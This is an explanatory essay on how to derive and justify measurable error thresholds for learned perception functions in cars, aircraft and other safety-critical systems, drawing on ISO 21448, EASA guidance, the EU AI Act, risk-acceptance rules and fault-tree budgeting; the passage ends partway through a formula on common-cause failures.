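# Setting measurable acceptance thresholds for machine-learning functions in safety-critical systems

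## What an acceptance threshold for a learned function is, and who asks for one

An acceptance threshold for a learned function is a limit, fixed in advance, on how often that function may give a wrong output in service. A learned function is part of a larger system, such as the part that finds road signs in camera images, and its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Makers of cars, aircraft, trains and medical devices want to use such functions where an error can injure or kill. Before they may do so, someone has to set the limit, and someone has to show that the function stays within it.

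Miss rate is more useful than accuracy for setting a limit on how many stop signs a car's detector may miss. It is the share of signs present that the detector fails to report. Engineers measure accuracy on a test set, which is a collection of labelled images kept out of training. If 500 of the 10,000 images in a test set show a stop sign, a program that always outputs "no sign" is 95% accurate but misses all 500.

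A miss rate of 5% could refer to encounters, meaning the car's complete approaches to a sign, or to single images. If the detector fails to report the sign in 5% of encounters, a car that meets 20 stop signs a day passes about one unreported sign daily. If it misses the sign in 5% of images, the car might still almost never miss a sign, because the camera takes dozens of images on the way to a junction and the car may need only a few good ones. But it might also miss the same few signs every day, because a branch that hides a sign in one image usually hides it in the next. A threshold per encounter is therefore a different number from a threshold per image.

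A miss can create a hazard, which is a condition of the whole system that can lead to harm, such as a car entering a junction at speed when it should have stopped. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and the same miss can carry very different risks in different situations. For example, missing a speed-limit sign matters less on an empty highway than on a busy one (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025, *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*). A false alarm, which is a report of something that is not there or does not apply, can also hurt people. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that stops abruptly on a motorway because of a sign meant only for traffic leaving it.

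A detector typically scores each possible sign and reports those that score above a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off usually reduces misses but increases false alarms. Engineers also call this cut-off a threshold, but it is a setting inside the detector, whereas the acceptance threshold is a limit on the errors that remain once someone has chosen that setting.

Safety engineers state targets at three levels. The acceptance criterion applies to the whole vehicle and sets the level above which risk counts as unreasonable, for instance a maximum number of injuries per million hours of driving. Developers can hardly measure injuries before the vehicle is on sale, so they choose a validation target, a measurable value from which they can argue that the vehicle meets the criterion. It might be the number of times per million test kilometres that the car fails to stop where it should. Both terms come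 from ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise in road vehicles even though nothing has broken. A performance target limits a measured error of one element, such as the detector's permitted miss rate. That miss rate is meaningful for safety only if someone can connect it to the other two levels.

The assurance case, or safety case, makes the connection. Paterson and colleagues describe it as evidence together with a clear and defensible argument for a claim about a system's safety in a particular operating context. Every such claim is tied to an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions of place, weather, traffic and so on for which the designers intended the system. Paterson and colleagues separate assuring safety from making claims about a model's reliability or performance, since the same detector with the same miss rate may be acceptable in one vehicle but not in another.

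### Why ordinary software gets no failure rate

Although software has controlled aircraft and car brakes for decades, the idea of a permitted error rate for software is mostly new. In civil aviation, as Pai (2025) explains in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, engineers first work out how severe the effects of each hazard would be and then set a quantitative safety objective, an upper limit on the hazard's average probability. They divide this limit among the parts of the aircraft and can check each hardware part's share, but they don't assign a share to software because the prevailing guidelines deliberately avoid the notion of failure probability there. Software instead gets a development assurance level, which requires a more rigorous process for finding and correcting mistakes when the consequences of a failure are worse. The car industry's ISO 26262 works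 in much the same way. For each of its integrity levels, A to D, it recommends design and testing methods but gives no failure rate for the software to achieve.

Unlike a brake valve, a conventional program does not wear out. When it gives a wrong output, somebody made a mistake in the code or in the requirement behind it, and the program will repeat the wrong output whenever the same circumstances recur. The proper response is to find and remove the mistake, so a rule that the program may be wrong once in a thousand times would look like permission to leave known mistakes in place.

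But the practice needs a specification, because a mistake is a departure from what the program was supposed to do, and the functions that people hand over to machine learning usually don't have a complete one. Shahbeigi and Hawkins give the example of the word "pedestrian", which earlier researchers had called inherently unspecifiable. Anyone can recognise a pedestrian, but it is much harder to write a rule that covers a child in a costume, a man pushing a bicycle and a pair of legs behind a van in terms of the roughly six million numbers that make up one high-definition colour image. Developers therefore use a data set of examples in place of the specification. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the US National Academies, notes that such a specification is always incomplete, since nobody can collect an example of every possible input. Safety then depends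 on an assumption of smoothness, which is that an input between two training examples will produce an output between their labels. Learning algorithms do not always produce functions that meet this assumption.

The labels are also open to dispute. Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite an experiment in which people sorted a set of web pages twice, four weeks apart, and on average matched their own earlier choices only 81% of the time. Road-sign labels are probably more consistent, because a stop sign is less ambiguous than a web page. Still, some of the errors counted against the detector will be mistakes or debatable choices by the person who labelled the image.

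Salay and Czarnecki have proposed that developers specify at least part of the task, and Shahbeigi and Hawkins consider this workable. A partial specification might, for example, describe a pedestrian as a jointed wire figure, which would give engineers some properties to check. The difficulty is deciding how much partial specification is enough, which Shahbeigi and Hawkins leave open. Proof is also limited. The National Academies report that mathematical methods can certify a network against certain small changes to the pixels, but that these methods cover narrow classes of change and do not scale to large networks. The Academies conclude that verification has to rely on testing, including testing to estimate error rates.

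The old argument fails for a learned function because rigorous development does not justify presuming that the finished product is correct. Rigour still matters, since careless data collection will certainly make the function worse. But a team can follow every step of a good process and still end up with a detector that misses some signs. Everyone involved knows this before the work begins, so somebody has to say how many errors are tolerable.

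### How a deterministic network can have a failure probability

Pai points out that once training has fixed a network, the same input always produces the same output, so an image that the network gets wrong once it will get wrong every time. The aviation standards body EUROCAE, on the page of its working group WG-114, nevertheless attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI systems, in contrast to other avionics software, and Shahbeigi and Hawkins also call machine-learning components non-deterministic. Taken literally, this is wrong for a network that no longer learns after training. What does it mean, then, to say that such a network fails with a probability of one in a thousand?

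The answer is that the chance lies in the inputs. Nobody knows which image the camera will deliver next, but some images are more common than others. Let p(x) be the probability that input x occurs in use, and let e(x) be 1 if the network's output for x is wrong and 0 if it is right. Pai then defines the probability of failure as

P(failure) = Σ e(x) · p(x),

where the sum runs over all possible inputs. (For continuous inputs an integral replaces the sum.) In words: collect all the inputs on which the network errs, and add up how often each of them turns up. Nothing in the network is random. The result is the share of wrong outputs in an endless sequence of inputs that arrive with the frequencies p(x), and those frequencies make up the operational profile.

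An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the profile. Inputs can be grouped by weather, and the sum can then be taken group by group.

| Condition | Share of images in use | Share of these that the network gets wrong | Contribution to failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| Rain | 9% | 1% | 0.09% |
| Fog at night | 1% | 20% | 0.20% |
| All conditions | 100% | | 0.38% |

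Night fog accounts for one image in a hundred and for more than half of the failures. If the same car moves to a foggy coast, where night fog makes up 10% of the images and clear daylight 81%, the failure probability rises to about 2.2%, nearly six times as much, though the network is unchanged. The National Academies describe the same effect in medicine, where an imaging system trained on patients of a university hospital has a higher error rate at another hospital with a very different mix of patients, because cases that were rare have become common.

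The developer can also lower the failure probability in the example from 0.38% to about 0.18%, without retraining, by excluding night fog from the ODD. But something must then recognise the fog and stop the system from operating in it. The National Academies warn that if another learned function does this using the same camera, it will make errors of its own.

One could write the same sum for a conventional program, which is just as deterministic. Aviation engineers do not, because they aim to make every e(x) zero and treat any exception as a defect to repair. With a learned function, they expect some e(x) to remain nonzero, and they use a probability for that reason rather than because of any randomness in the machine.

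The formula counts all wrong outputs alike, whether the detector misses a sign 80 metres away or one directly in front of the car, so anyone setting a safety threshold has to specify which errors count. It also averages over all conditions, so a detector can meet a limit of 0.5% overall and still be close to useless in one condition, as the table shows.

### What the rules require, and what they leave open

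For road vehicles, the most specific document is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) finished in 2024. It is a publicly available specification, a form ISO uses for material that has not gone through the full procedure for an international standard. It describes a framework for the whole life of an AI system in a vehicle. The clause on deriving safety requirements for the AI system includes about one page, under supervised learning, on metrics, measurements and the design of thresholds. The clause on assurance arguments covers the role of quantitative targets alongside qualitative arguments, which is sensible because a measured miss rate is one piece of evidence and cannot support the argument on its own. The document gives developers a method, but they still have to derive the permitted miss rate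 for their own function, because a framework for every learned function in a road vehicle can't specify a figure for each one.

Aviation authorities have gone further in tying the measured error to the safety assessment. In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, which is guidance and not yet law. EASA expects applicants to carry out a safety assessment for every AI-based system. Where that assessment has to be quantitative, the performance metrics should provide a conservative estimate of the probability of each failure mode of the learned component. EASA expects this estimate in addition to an assurance level of the kind used for conventional software.

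The paper outlines nine steps for getting from one to the other. The applicant describes the inputs, the outputs and any conventional processing before and after the model, lists the ways the component can fail, picks metrics with provisional thresholds, and works out how the metrics translate into failure probabilities. A model usually does worse on new data than on the data used to develop it, so the applicant then has to estimate this gap and add a margin for it. If the margin is unacceptably large, the applicant must constrain the learning process more tightly or change the design of the system. In the remaining steps, the applicant examines how later processing changes the failure probabilities, looks for regions of the ODD where errors are concentrated, and turns the results into safety requirements. EASA points out that these error figures are averages and that applicants should take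 this into account.

EASA acknowledges in a footnote that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is challenging and needs further investigation. For now, the agency will not accept learned components that contain items at the two highest development assurance levels, A and B, which aviation reserves for functions whose failure could have the most serious effects. Pai, writing a year later, found that the available guidance did not make clear how to derive a valid performance requirement from a safety objective, which metrics a developer may use, or what values are admissible. This criticism seems to fit the nine steps. The fourth, translating a metric into a failure probability, is the hard part, and EASA tells applicants to do it without showing them how.

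EASA is now turning the guidance into regulation. Its first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, is dated 10 November 2025, and the proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper is dated 3 June 2026 (EASA, 2026). The new issue extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and operations in which the human user may be absent. Comments on the formal proposal closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them by September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026). EASA plans a second proposal to apply the general rules to individual fields of aviation.

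The industry's own standard is late. SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019 to write it, as ARP6983 and ED-324, and a draft went out for public comment on 1 August 2025. The committee's slides from that month gave June 2026 as the publication target, but EUROCAE now lists the document as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. The target for a companion volume on use cases is June 2027, so applicants will not have a worked example agreed by the industry until then at the earliest.

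The European Union's AI Act comes closest to making a threshold a legal duty. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to run a risk management process and to test their systems before putting them on the market. They must test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that were defined beforehand and suit the system's intended purpose, so they cannot test first and then declare the result good enough. The article does not specify a metric or a value. Technical standards were supposed to help with that, but they are behind schedule. A Council of the EU draft of the Digital Omnibus, the law that amends the Act, lists their delay as one reason for the amendments. The omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). It postpones the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems classed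 as high-risk because of their use, such as those in recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Article 9 does not apply directly to many of the systems that matter most here. An annex to the Act sorts product laws into two sections. As adopted in 2024, Section A includes medical devices, machinery and lifts, and Article 9 applies to them. Section B includes cars, aircraft and railways, for which the Act only instructs the EU to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes rules for those sectors. This is why EASA presents its NPA 2025-07 as a response to the Act. During the negotiations on the omnibus, the European Parliament wanted to move every law in Section A to Section B. The presidency of the Council of the EU (2026) noted in April that there was no support in the Council for this change, which would have largely exempted medical devices and the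 other sectors from the high-risk rules for the foreseeable future. A manufacturer has to check which section of the amended annex covers its product.

None of these documents gives the number, and it is hard to see how they could, because the right number varies so much with the system around the function and the conditions of use. York's own methods have the same gap. AMLAS, presented by Paterson and colleagues, is a six-stage procedure for building a safety case around a learned component. Shahbeigi and Hawkins acknowledge that neither AMLAS nor its counterpart for whole autonomous systems gives detailed guidance on how to write the safety requirements.

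The developer has to derive the threshold in steps, starting from the risk that society will tolerate from the whole system. The first step is to give the learned function a share of the permitted failures. The developer then converts that share into a limit per encounter, and that into a limit on an error that engineers can measure in test data, using a metric that counts the dangerous errors. Finally, the developer must gather enough data to show that the function meets the limit, make sure that the data cover the operating conditions, and find another argument for events too rare to appear in any test.

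## How much risk the whole system may carry

ISO 21448 gives manufacturers four established rules for setting the acceptance criterion and allows others. The rules can lead to quite different criteria for the same car, and one does not produce a number.

### Four rules for tolerable risk

ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable", is mostly a rule about when a manufacturer may stop spending money on safety. Above an upper limit of risk, the system may not operate. Below a lower limit, nobody has to do more. Between the two, the manufacturer must adopt every safety measure whose cost is not out of proportion to the harm it prevents. One way to write this is that a measure is compulsory if

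C ≤ d · v · ΔH,

where C is the cost of the measure, ΔH the expected harm it prevents, v the money value of preventing one unit of harm, and d a factor of at least one that tilts the decision towards safety. Suppose a heated camera cover costs €40 per car and prevents one death for every 100,000 cars over their lifetime. If preventing a death is worth €3 million, the benefit is €30 per car. With d = 2 the manufacturer has to fit the cover, because €40 is less than €60. The rule gives a decision on each measure but no failure rate. The permitted risk is whatever remains once the reasonable measures run out, and it falls as technology gets cheaper.

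Under GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, French for "overall at least as good"), a new technical system may carry no more risk than a comparable existing one (R(new) ≤ R(existing)). If a predecessor has a known safety record, its risk level sets the limit. But developers often turn to machine learning because no earlier technical system could do the job, so there is no predecessor to compare with.

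Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) starts from the existing death rate in the age group where it is lowest, R(min). A new system may add at most a small fraction f of that rate: R(new) ≤ f · R(min). European railway engineers conventionally use a base rate of 2 deaths per 10,000 people a year and a fraction of one twentieth, which allows one death per 100,000 people a year. For someone who spends 300 hours a year in an automated car, this is about 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, or one death in 30 million hours.

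Positive risk balance requires an automated vehicle to pose less risk than human drivers doing the same kind of driving: R(automated) < R(human). R(human) is estimated from accident statistics. This limit is usually easier to meet than one from MEM, because people accept a lot of risk on the road. It depends heavily on whether the comparison is with average drivers or careful ones.

Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, know of only one alternative to these four, "effectively no fleet incidents". They count all of the rules as quantitative because each needs a benchmark to compare the risk against. That label seems to fit ALARP less well, because its benchmark is a judgement about whether further measures are feasible.

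### Figures that authorities have published

Civil aviation sets its limits by severity. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) summarises the scale, which sorts aircraft-level failure conditions into five classes: no safety impact, minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic. A minor condition might give the crew slightly more work, while a catastrophic one typically destroys the aircraft. Only the three most severe classes have numerical limits. A catastrophic failure condition must occur less than once in a billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour), and for large aeroplanes the customary limits are 10⁻⁷ per hour for hazardous conditions and 10⁻⁵ for major ones.

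The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles that drive within a predefined area, drive a fixed route between two points, or park themselves. It requires the manufacturer to define acceptance criteria, taking into account accident data, the performance of competent and careful human drivers, and the state of the art. A footnote gives 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation as an indicative overall criterion that "could be considered". Manufacturers may use other metrics if they can show that the risk is not unreasonable compared with similar transport services.

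At the EU limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, a fleet of 10,000 vehicles that each run 3,000 hours a year could cause three deaths a year on average. This limit cannot be compared directly with aviation's 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is a hundred times smaller but applies to a single failure condition rather than to all deaths together. If one catastrophic aircraft failure condition occurred exactly at its limit and killed 200 people each time, it would cause 2 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, twice the EU limit.

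The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, says in its guidance on the regulation that the 10⁻⁷ figure comes from aggregate data on EU road accidents. The figure therefore reflects neither careful drivers nor the state of the art, although the regulation tells manufacturers to consider both where data exist. A manufacturer that relies on this figure alone has probably set too lenient a criterion. The JRC also suggests that manufacturers may allow for the public's lower tolerance of crashes by automated vehicles, and that it may be good practice to tighten the criteria over time.

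The regulation also defines unreasonable risk as an overall risk to occupants and other road users that is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Equal risk is therefore acceptable, which is close to GAMAB with a human driver as the existing system. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules in March 2026. It lifted the cap of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type and year for self-parking systems and left the 10⁻⁷ footnote unchanged.

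On 24 June 2026, the UN forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving. An automated driving system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, and its manufacturer must demonstrate that it poses no unreasonable risk, according to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The manufacturer then has to express the competent-driver benchmark as a rate.

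The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that countries voted on identical rules under two treaties. Under a 1958 agreement with 62 parties, a vehicle produced in one country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China do not belong to it, but they were among 13 countries that voted to add the rules to a 1998 agreement, which has no such mutual recognition. The new regulation under the 1958 agreement is number 185 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). WAM expected the rules to enter into force in about a month, but the secretary of the working party behind them told the news agency AFP that he expected January 2027. The later date seems safer for planning because it comes from a named official.

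### From acceptance criterion to validation target

Betschinske and colleagues work through ISO 21448 using the standard's own example, automatic emergency braking, which brakes the car when it predicts a collision. If the function brakes for something that isn't there, the car may be hit from behind.

The manufacturer begins by asking whether people can generally control this hazard, or whether it generally does no harm. If either were true, the manufacturer could set it aside. Neither is true of unintended braking, so it needs an acceptance criterion. The standard's example takes human drivers as the benchmark: the system may brake without cause no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. The average distance between such collisions is

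B = M / A,

where M is the distance that all vehicles in the country drive in a year and A is the number of rear-end collisions in that year. To be on the safe side, the manufacturer uses the highest plausible M and the lowest plausible A. It can add a safety factor above one, and a further factor below one to correct for collisions that followed justified braking.

With invented figures of 600 billion kilometres and 200,000 collisions, B is 3 million kilometres. The tolerable rate A(H) is then one event per 3 million kilometres. The standard turns this into a validation target, the distance τ that test cars must drive without a single unintended braking:

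τ = −ln(α) / A(H).

Here α is the accepted chance that a system that is too dangerous passes the test by luck. The formula assumes that the events occur independently and at a constant rate. For α = 5%, −ln(α) is about 3, so the target is 9 million kilometres.

Betschinske and colleagues argue that the benchmark is too strict in one respect, because many unintended brakings do not lead to a collision, and too lenient in another. The argument for the system is that it prevents more rear-end collisions than it causes. Since no emergency brake prevents all of them, it should cause fewer than human drivers do now.

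### From harm to hazardous behaviour

The standard has a remedy for the excessive strictness, which is to divide the tolerable rate of harm by the probability that the behaviour leads to harm:

R(HB) = A(H) / [P(E|HB) · P(C|E) · P(S|C)].

R(HB) is the tolerable rate of the hazardous behaviour, and the vertical bar means "given that". P(E|HB) is the probability of exposure, meaning that someone is in a position to be hurt when the behaviour occurs. P(C|E) is the probability that nobody then avoids the accident, and P(S|C) is the probability that the accident causes an injury of the severity in question.

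The following table uses illustrative numbers to apply the formula to two errors an automated car might make, with the same tolerable rate of serious injury for each.

| | Braking for no reason | Not braking for a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerable rate of serious injury | 10⁻⁷ per hour | 10⁻⁷ per hour |
| Somebody is in a position to get hurt | 0.2 | 1 |
| Nobody avoids the accident | 0.05 | 0.5 |
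| The accident causes serious injury | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Product of the three probabilities | 0.001 | 0.4 |
| Tolerable rate of the behaviour | 10⁻⁴ per hour | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour |

The car is allowed to brake for no reason at most once in 10,000 hours and to miss braking for a pedestrian at most once in 4 million hours, a limit 400 times tighter. A pedestrian detector can contribute to the first failure through false alarms and to the second through misses. The conversion also shortens the test for unjustified braking. At α = 5%, showing that it stays within its limit takes about 30,000 hours without an event, instead of the 30 million needed for a direct comparison with 10⁻⁷.

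Every probability below one loosens the limit, so manufacturers have a reason to choose low estimates. If following drivers fail to react in 15% of cases rather than the assumed 5%, the limit in the first column is three times too generous. Betschinske and colleagues point out that the formula includes no confidence levels for its probabilities, though they think this may be acceptable for setting a limit, since many established benchmarks have none either.

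Putze and colleagues find three faults in the formula. Its conditions are incomplete, because the severity of an accident can depend on the behaviour that led to it as well as on the failure to avoid it. The formula also treats the hazardous behaviour as the only possible cause of the harm. And it takes the three probabilities as known from field data, although they partly depend on the system. Putze and colleagues illustrate the last two faults with sheets of ice on the roof of a lorry. An automated car might follow too closely because it detects the ice poorly, and a sheet falls on it. Or it might start to swerve when the ice falls, break off because there is a vehicle in the next lane, and be hit by the ice anyway. Both chains lead to the same injury and have to be counted together. How often the car is behind a lorry depends on how it plans routes, for instance whether it favours motorways.

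Their replacement adds up all the known chains:

P(H) ≤ Σ P(T) · P(B|T) · P(E|B,T) · P(H|E,B,T).

H is the harm, T a triggering condition such as ice on the lorry, B a hazardous behaviour and E a hazardous event, in which the hazard meets a situation where it can do harm. The sum runs over all combinations, or chains, of T, B and E. It is an upper bound because it counts twice any case in which two chains occur together. Each chain is weighted by how often its trigger occurs. This matters because simply adding up residual risks from rare conditions can lead to wrong conclusions, as the JRC warns.

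The new formula is more correct but much harder to use, because a manufacturer now needs four estimates for every chain and has to justify each of them for its own system. Putze and colleagues leave open how to obtain these estimates. Their bound also holds only if all harm comes through identified chains, so it does not cover triggering conditions that nobody has thought of.

### Terms that refer to each other

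Testers must be able to recognise hazardous behaviour to measure how often it occurs. Putze and colleagues found that ISO 21448 does not define it. The standard defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by hazardous behaviour of the vehicle. Its diagrams show hazardous behaviour resulting when a triggering condition activates functional insufficiencies, which are weaknesses in the system's specification or performance. But the standard defines both functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions by their contribution to hazardous behaviour, so the definitions are circular. As a result, even the "safety of the intended functionality", the subject of the standard, has no clear definition.

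Other terms have smaller problems. ISO 21448 borrows "exposure" from ISO 26262, where it refers to breakdowns, which ISO 21448 does not cover. "Controllability" covers only what the people involved can do to avoid harm, although in a driverless car the system itself may react. It is also unclear whether a "hazardous event" happens at one moment or extends over time.

Putze and colleagues remove the circularity by starting from harm. They define a hazard as a potential source of harm, following ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for writers of safety standards. Hazardous behaviour is then behaviour that can lead to a hazard, and the remaining terms build on that. Doing nothing can be hazardous behaviour, such as keeping the same distance behind a lorry with ice on its roof. They also redefine exposure to fit hazards that arise without a breakdown, include the system in what can control a situation,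 and tie a hazardous event to a point in time.

This makes the terms consistent, but testers still need to know what to count. Almost any braking can lead to a hazard if the driver behind is close enough, so a manufacturer that wants a rate has to set a measurable threshold, such as deceleration above a certain value for longer than a certain time. The choice of threshold can change the measured rate considerably.

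### A second criterion beside the target

A fixed target and ALARP each have a weakness when used alone. Suppose the best available sign classifier gets one stop sign in 200 wrong, and no reasonable expense would improve it. Its developers have satisfied ALARP, yet a car that relied on it would regularly fail to yield to other road users. Under a fixed target, once the classifier meets the target, its developers have no reason to adopt a cheap measure that would halve the remaining errors.

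Some safety researchers have therefore proposed that an assurance case for a learned function should argue separately that the function meets a quantitative target, derived from minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) or positive risk balance, at a stated level of confidence, and that the remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). In their example, a mobile robot in a factory has to recognise whether a person is giving way to it. The target is that the robot wrongly detects this signal in no more than one in N cases. ALARP requires the developers to keep improving the function as long as the improvement justifies the effort.

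The claim that risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) needs different evidence from the claim that the target is met. Developers collect evidence for ALARP while building and analysing the model. For example, they might keep searching for better training settings and record the point at which further searching stops helping. They then don't have to invent a pass mark for every quality measure, such as the share of a network's neurons that the tests activate, when nobody knows which value would be enough. A final test on data not used in development provides the evidence for the target, but not for ALARP.

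The developers have to do enough work to support whichever claim requires more. If reaching the target would cost more than ALARP would ever require them to spend, they may have to ask whether the product is worth building.

A critic can reply that nobody yet knows well enough which measures make a learned function safer, so a developer's claim to have done everything reasonable is hard to check. Proponents would strengthen the argument with data collected in operation. That will help later versions, but the first version has to go into service before such data exist. Its safety case therefore rests mainly on the numerical target, and the claim to have done everything reasonable is more useful for keeping developers from doing only enough to meet that target.

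### When an average hides who bears the risk

All the rates so far are averages, and an average can improve while one group becomes less safe. Suppose human drivers in a city cause 100 deaths a year, 70 among car occupants and 30 among pedestrians. Automated cars replace them and cause 80 deaths a year, 35 among occupants and 45 among pedestrians. The risk balance is positive because total deaths have fallen by a fifth, but pedestrian deaths have risen by half, and many of those pedestrians never chose to ride in an automated car. The EU's definition of unreasonable risk does not obviously rule this out, because it refers to the overall risk to occupants and other road users.

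ISO 21448, as quoted by Putze and colleagues, requires that a system meet its acceptance criteria and that no known scenario could lead to "unreasonable risk for specific road users". Betschinske and colleagues similarly distinguish macroscopic risk, the average risk to society, from microscopic risk, the risk in a single scenario, and hold that manufacturers must consider both. The ISO condition is useful, but it covers only known scenarios and leaves open how much risk to one group is unreasonable.

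The EU regulation also contains requirements that the system must meet whatever its average risk. For example, when driving at up to 60 km/h, it must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in full view at no more than 5 km/h, however well it protects its passengers. The JRC adds that assessing the residual risk of each scenario lets the approval authority identify the worst ones, where further measures are important. An authority that did this in the invented city would probably find the pedestrian deaths quickly.

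Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, suggests that safety requirements for the learned function may limit how errors are distributed as well as how many there are. They could cap the number of consecutive errors or require errors to be spread equally across classes of input. The second requirement would expose a detector that works well for adults and badly for children. But equal error rates do not produce equal risk, since a pedestrian the car fails to detect is much more likely to die than the occupant of an undetected car.

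The most direct reply is to give each group its own acceptance criterion. MEM suits this because it limits the risk to an individual. But each criterion needs its own evidence, and groups that rarely appear in traffic, such as wheelchair users, will also be rare in the test data. A strict rule that no group may be worse off could also keep the automated cars out of the invented city, which would mean 20 more deaths a year. The objection therefore shows that positive risk balance should not be the only criterion, but not that averages are useless. Somebody still has to decide how much extra risk to one group is justified by a gain for everyone else, because none of the four rules settles that.

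## Dividing the failure budget among components

A limit on the whole car's failures has to cover its brakes, computers and radar as well as its pedestrian detector, so the detector gets only part of it, called its failure budget. The car in the earlier example may fail to brake for a pedestrian at most 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour. If it has to brake for a pedestrian once every ten hours on average, it may fail in at most 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ of these encounters, or one in 400,000. Using a limit per encounter makes the rest of the calculation easier, because engineers can multiply two probabilities but not two hourly rates.

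### A small fault tree

A fault tree starts from the failure that engineers want to prevent, which they call the top event, and works back to the component failures that could cause it. Gates connect the levels. Under an OR gate, any one of the failures is enough to cause the event above. Under an AND gate, all of them have to occur together. For two failures with small probabilities p₁ and p₂,

OR: P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) ≈ p₁ + p₂

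AND: P = p₁ · p₂, if the failures are independent.

Suppose the car has a camera-based learned detector and a separate radar, and brakes if either reports a pedestrian. The figures are invented.

| Event, per encounter | Budget | Estimate after development |
|---|---|---|
| Car fails to brake (OR of the next three) | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Brakes fail | 0.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Computer or power supply fails | 0.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
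| Camera and radar both miss the pedestrian (AND of the next two) | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Radar misses the pedestrian | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Camera detector misses the pedestrian | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.8 × 10⁻⁴ |

To allocate the budget from the top down, the engineers subtract the shares of the brakes and the computer from the limit, which leaves 2 × 10⁻⁶ for missing the pedestrian. They expect the radar to miss 2% of pedestrians, so they divide by 0.02 to get the camera detector's limit of 10⁻⁴, or one missed pedestrian in 10,000 encounters.

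Engineers check the budgets from the bottom up, confirming that together they make the top event no more likely than its safety objective. Pai describes both the top-down allocation and this check as part of an aircraft's preliminary safety assessment. Engineers can repeat the calculation once they have estimates for the finished parts. In the last column of the table, the camera detector is better than its budget, but the car still fails the check because the radar misses 3% of pedestrians instead of the budgeted 2%. Unless the radar is improved, the camera detector needs a miss rate of at most 7.3 × 10⁻⁵, about one miss in 13,600 encounters. A learned function's budget is therefore sufficient only if the other parts meet theirs.

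Many other divisions would satisfy the same limit, and Pai notes that engineers choose among them using heuristics as well as the logic of the tree. But the gates show where an improvement helps most. Making the brakes and the computer ten times more reliable would raise the camera detector's budget by less than a quarter, while halving the radar's miss rate would double it. Removing the radar would cut the detector's budget to 2 × 10⁻⁶, or one miss in 500,000 encounters. Pai therefore calls a single channel the most demanding case and considers it a cautious starting point for his own example, an aircraft system that warns pilots of no-entry signs.

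False alarms need a separate fault tree. The car brakes when either sensor reports a pedestrian, so a false alarm from one sensor is enough to make it brake unnecessarily. The AND gate used for misses therefore becomes an OR gate for false alarms. With the second sensor added, the camera detector can be allowed a higher miss rate but must meet a stricter limit on false alarms.

### Contracts

One miss in 10,000 encounters means little until somebody says which encounters. A safety contract settles this in the form "if the inputs satisfy these assumptions, the function errs at most this often", or

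P(error | A) ≤ p,

where A stands for the assumptions. According to Pai, researchers working on pedestrian detection wrote such assume-guarantee contracts into their assurance case. A contract for the camera detector might assume that the lens is clean, the street is lit and at least half of the pedestrian is visible. It helps teams that work separately, because the supplier of the camera housing can take responsibility for the clean lens and the developers of the detector for the miss rate.

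The budget also has to cover encounters in which the assumptions don't hold. Let q be their share. The contract promises nothing about them, so a cautious engineer supposes that the detector misses every time:

P(miss) ≤ p · (1 − q) + q.

If the budget is 10⁻⁴ and the assumptions fail in 4 encounters out of 100,000 (q = 4 × 10⁻⁵), the detector has to achieve a failure rate of about 6 × 10⁻⁵ in the rest. If they fail in one encounter out of 1,000, no detector is good enough. Dirty lenses or pedestrians behind parked cars could easily cause that many violations. The developers then have to drop the assumption and test the detector under the harder condition, or make sure that another component detects the violation and slows the car down. A long list of assumptions does little to make a contract easier to fulfil, because it makes q harder to keep low.

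Later research evaluates such contracts with subjective logic, a calculus that records how uncertain a probability estimate is. Pai points out that this research does not explain how to choose p so that the system meets its safety objective. A fault tree can provide a value for p.

### Two channels that fail together

The AND gate in the tree multiplies the two miss rates, which is correct only if the misses are independent. Take two detectors that each miss 1% of pedestrians. With independent misses, both miss the same pedestrian in 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁴ of encounters. But a pedestrian in dark clothes at night is hard to see for both. One simple way to allow for this is a common-cause share β, the fraction of each detector's misses that come from a cause affecting both at once. If the remaining misses are independent,

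P(both miss) = β · p + ((1 − β) · p)².

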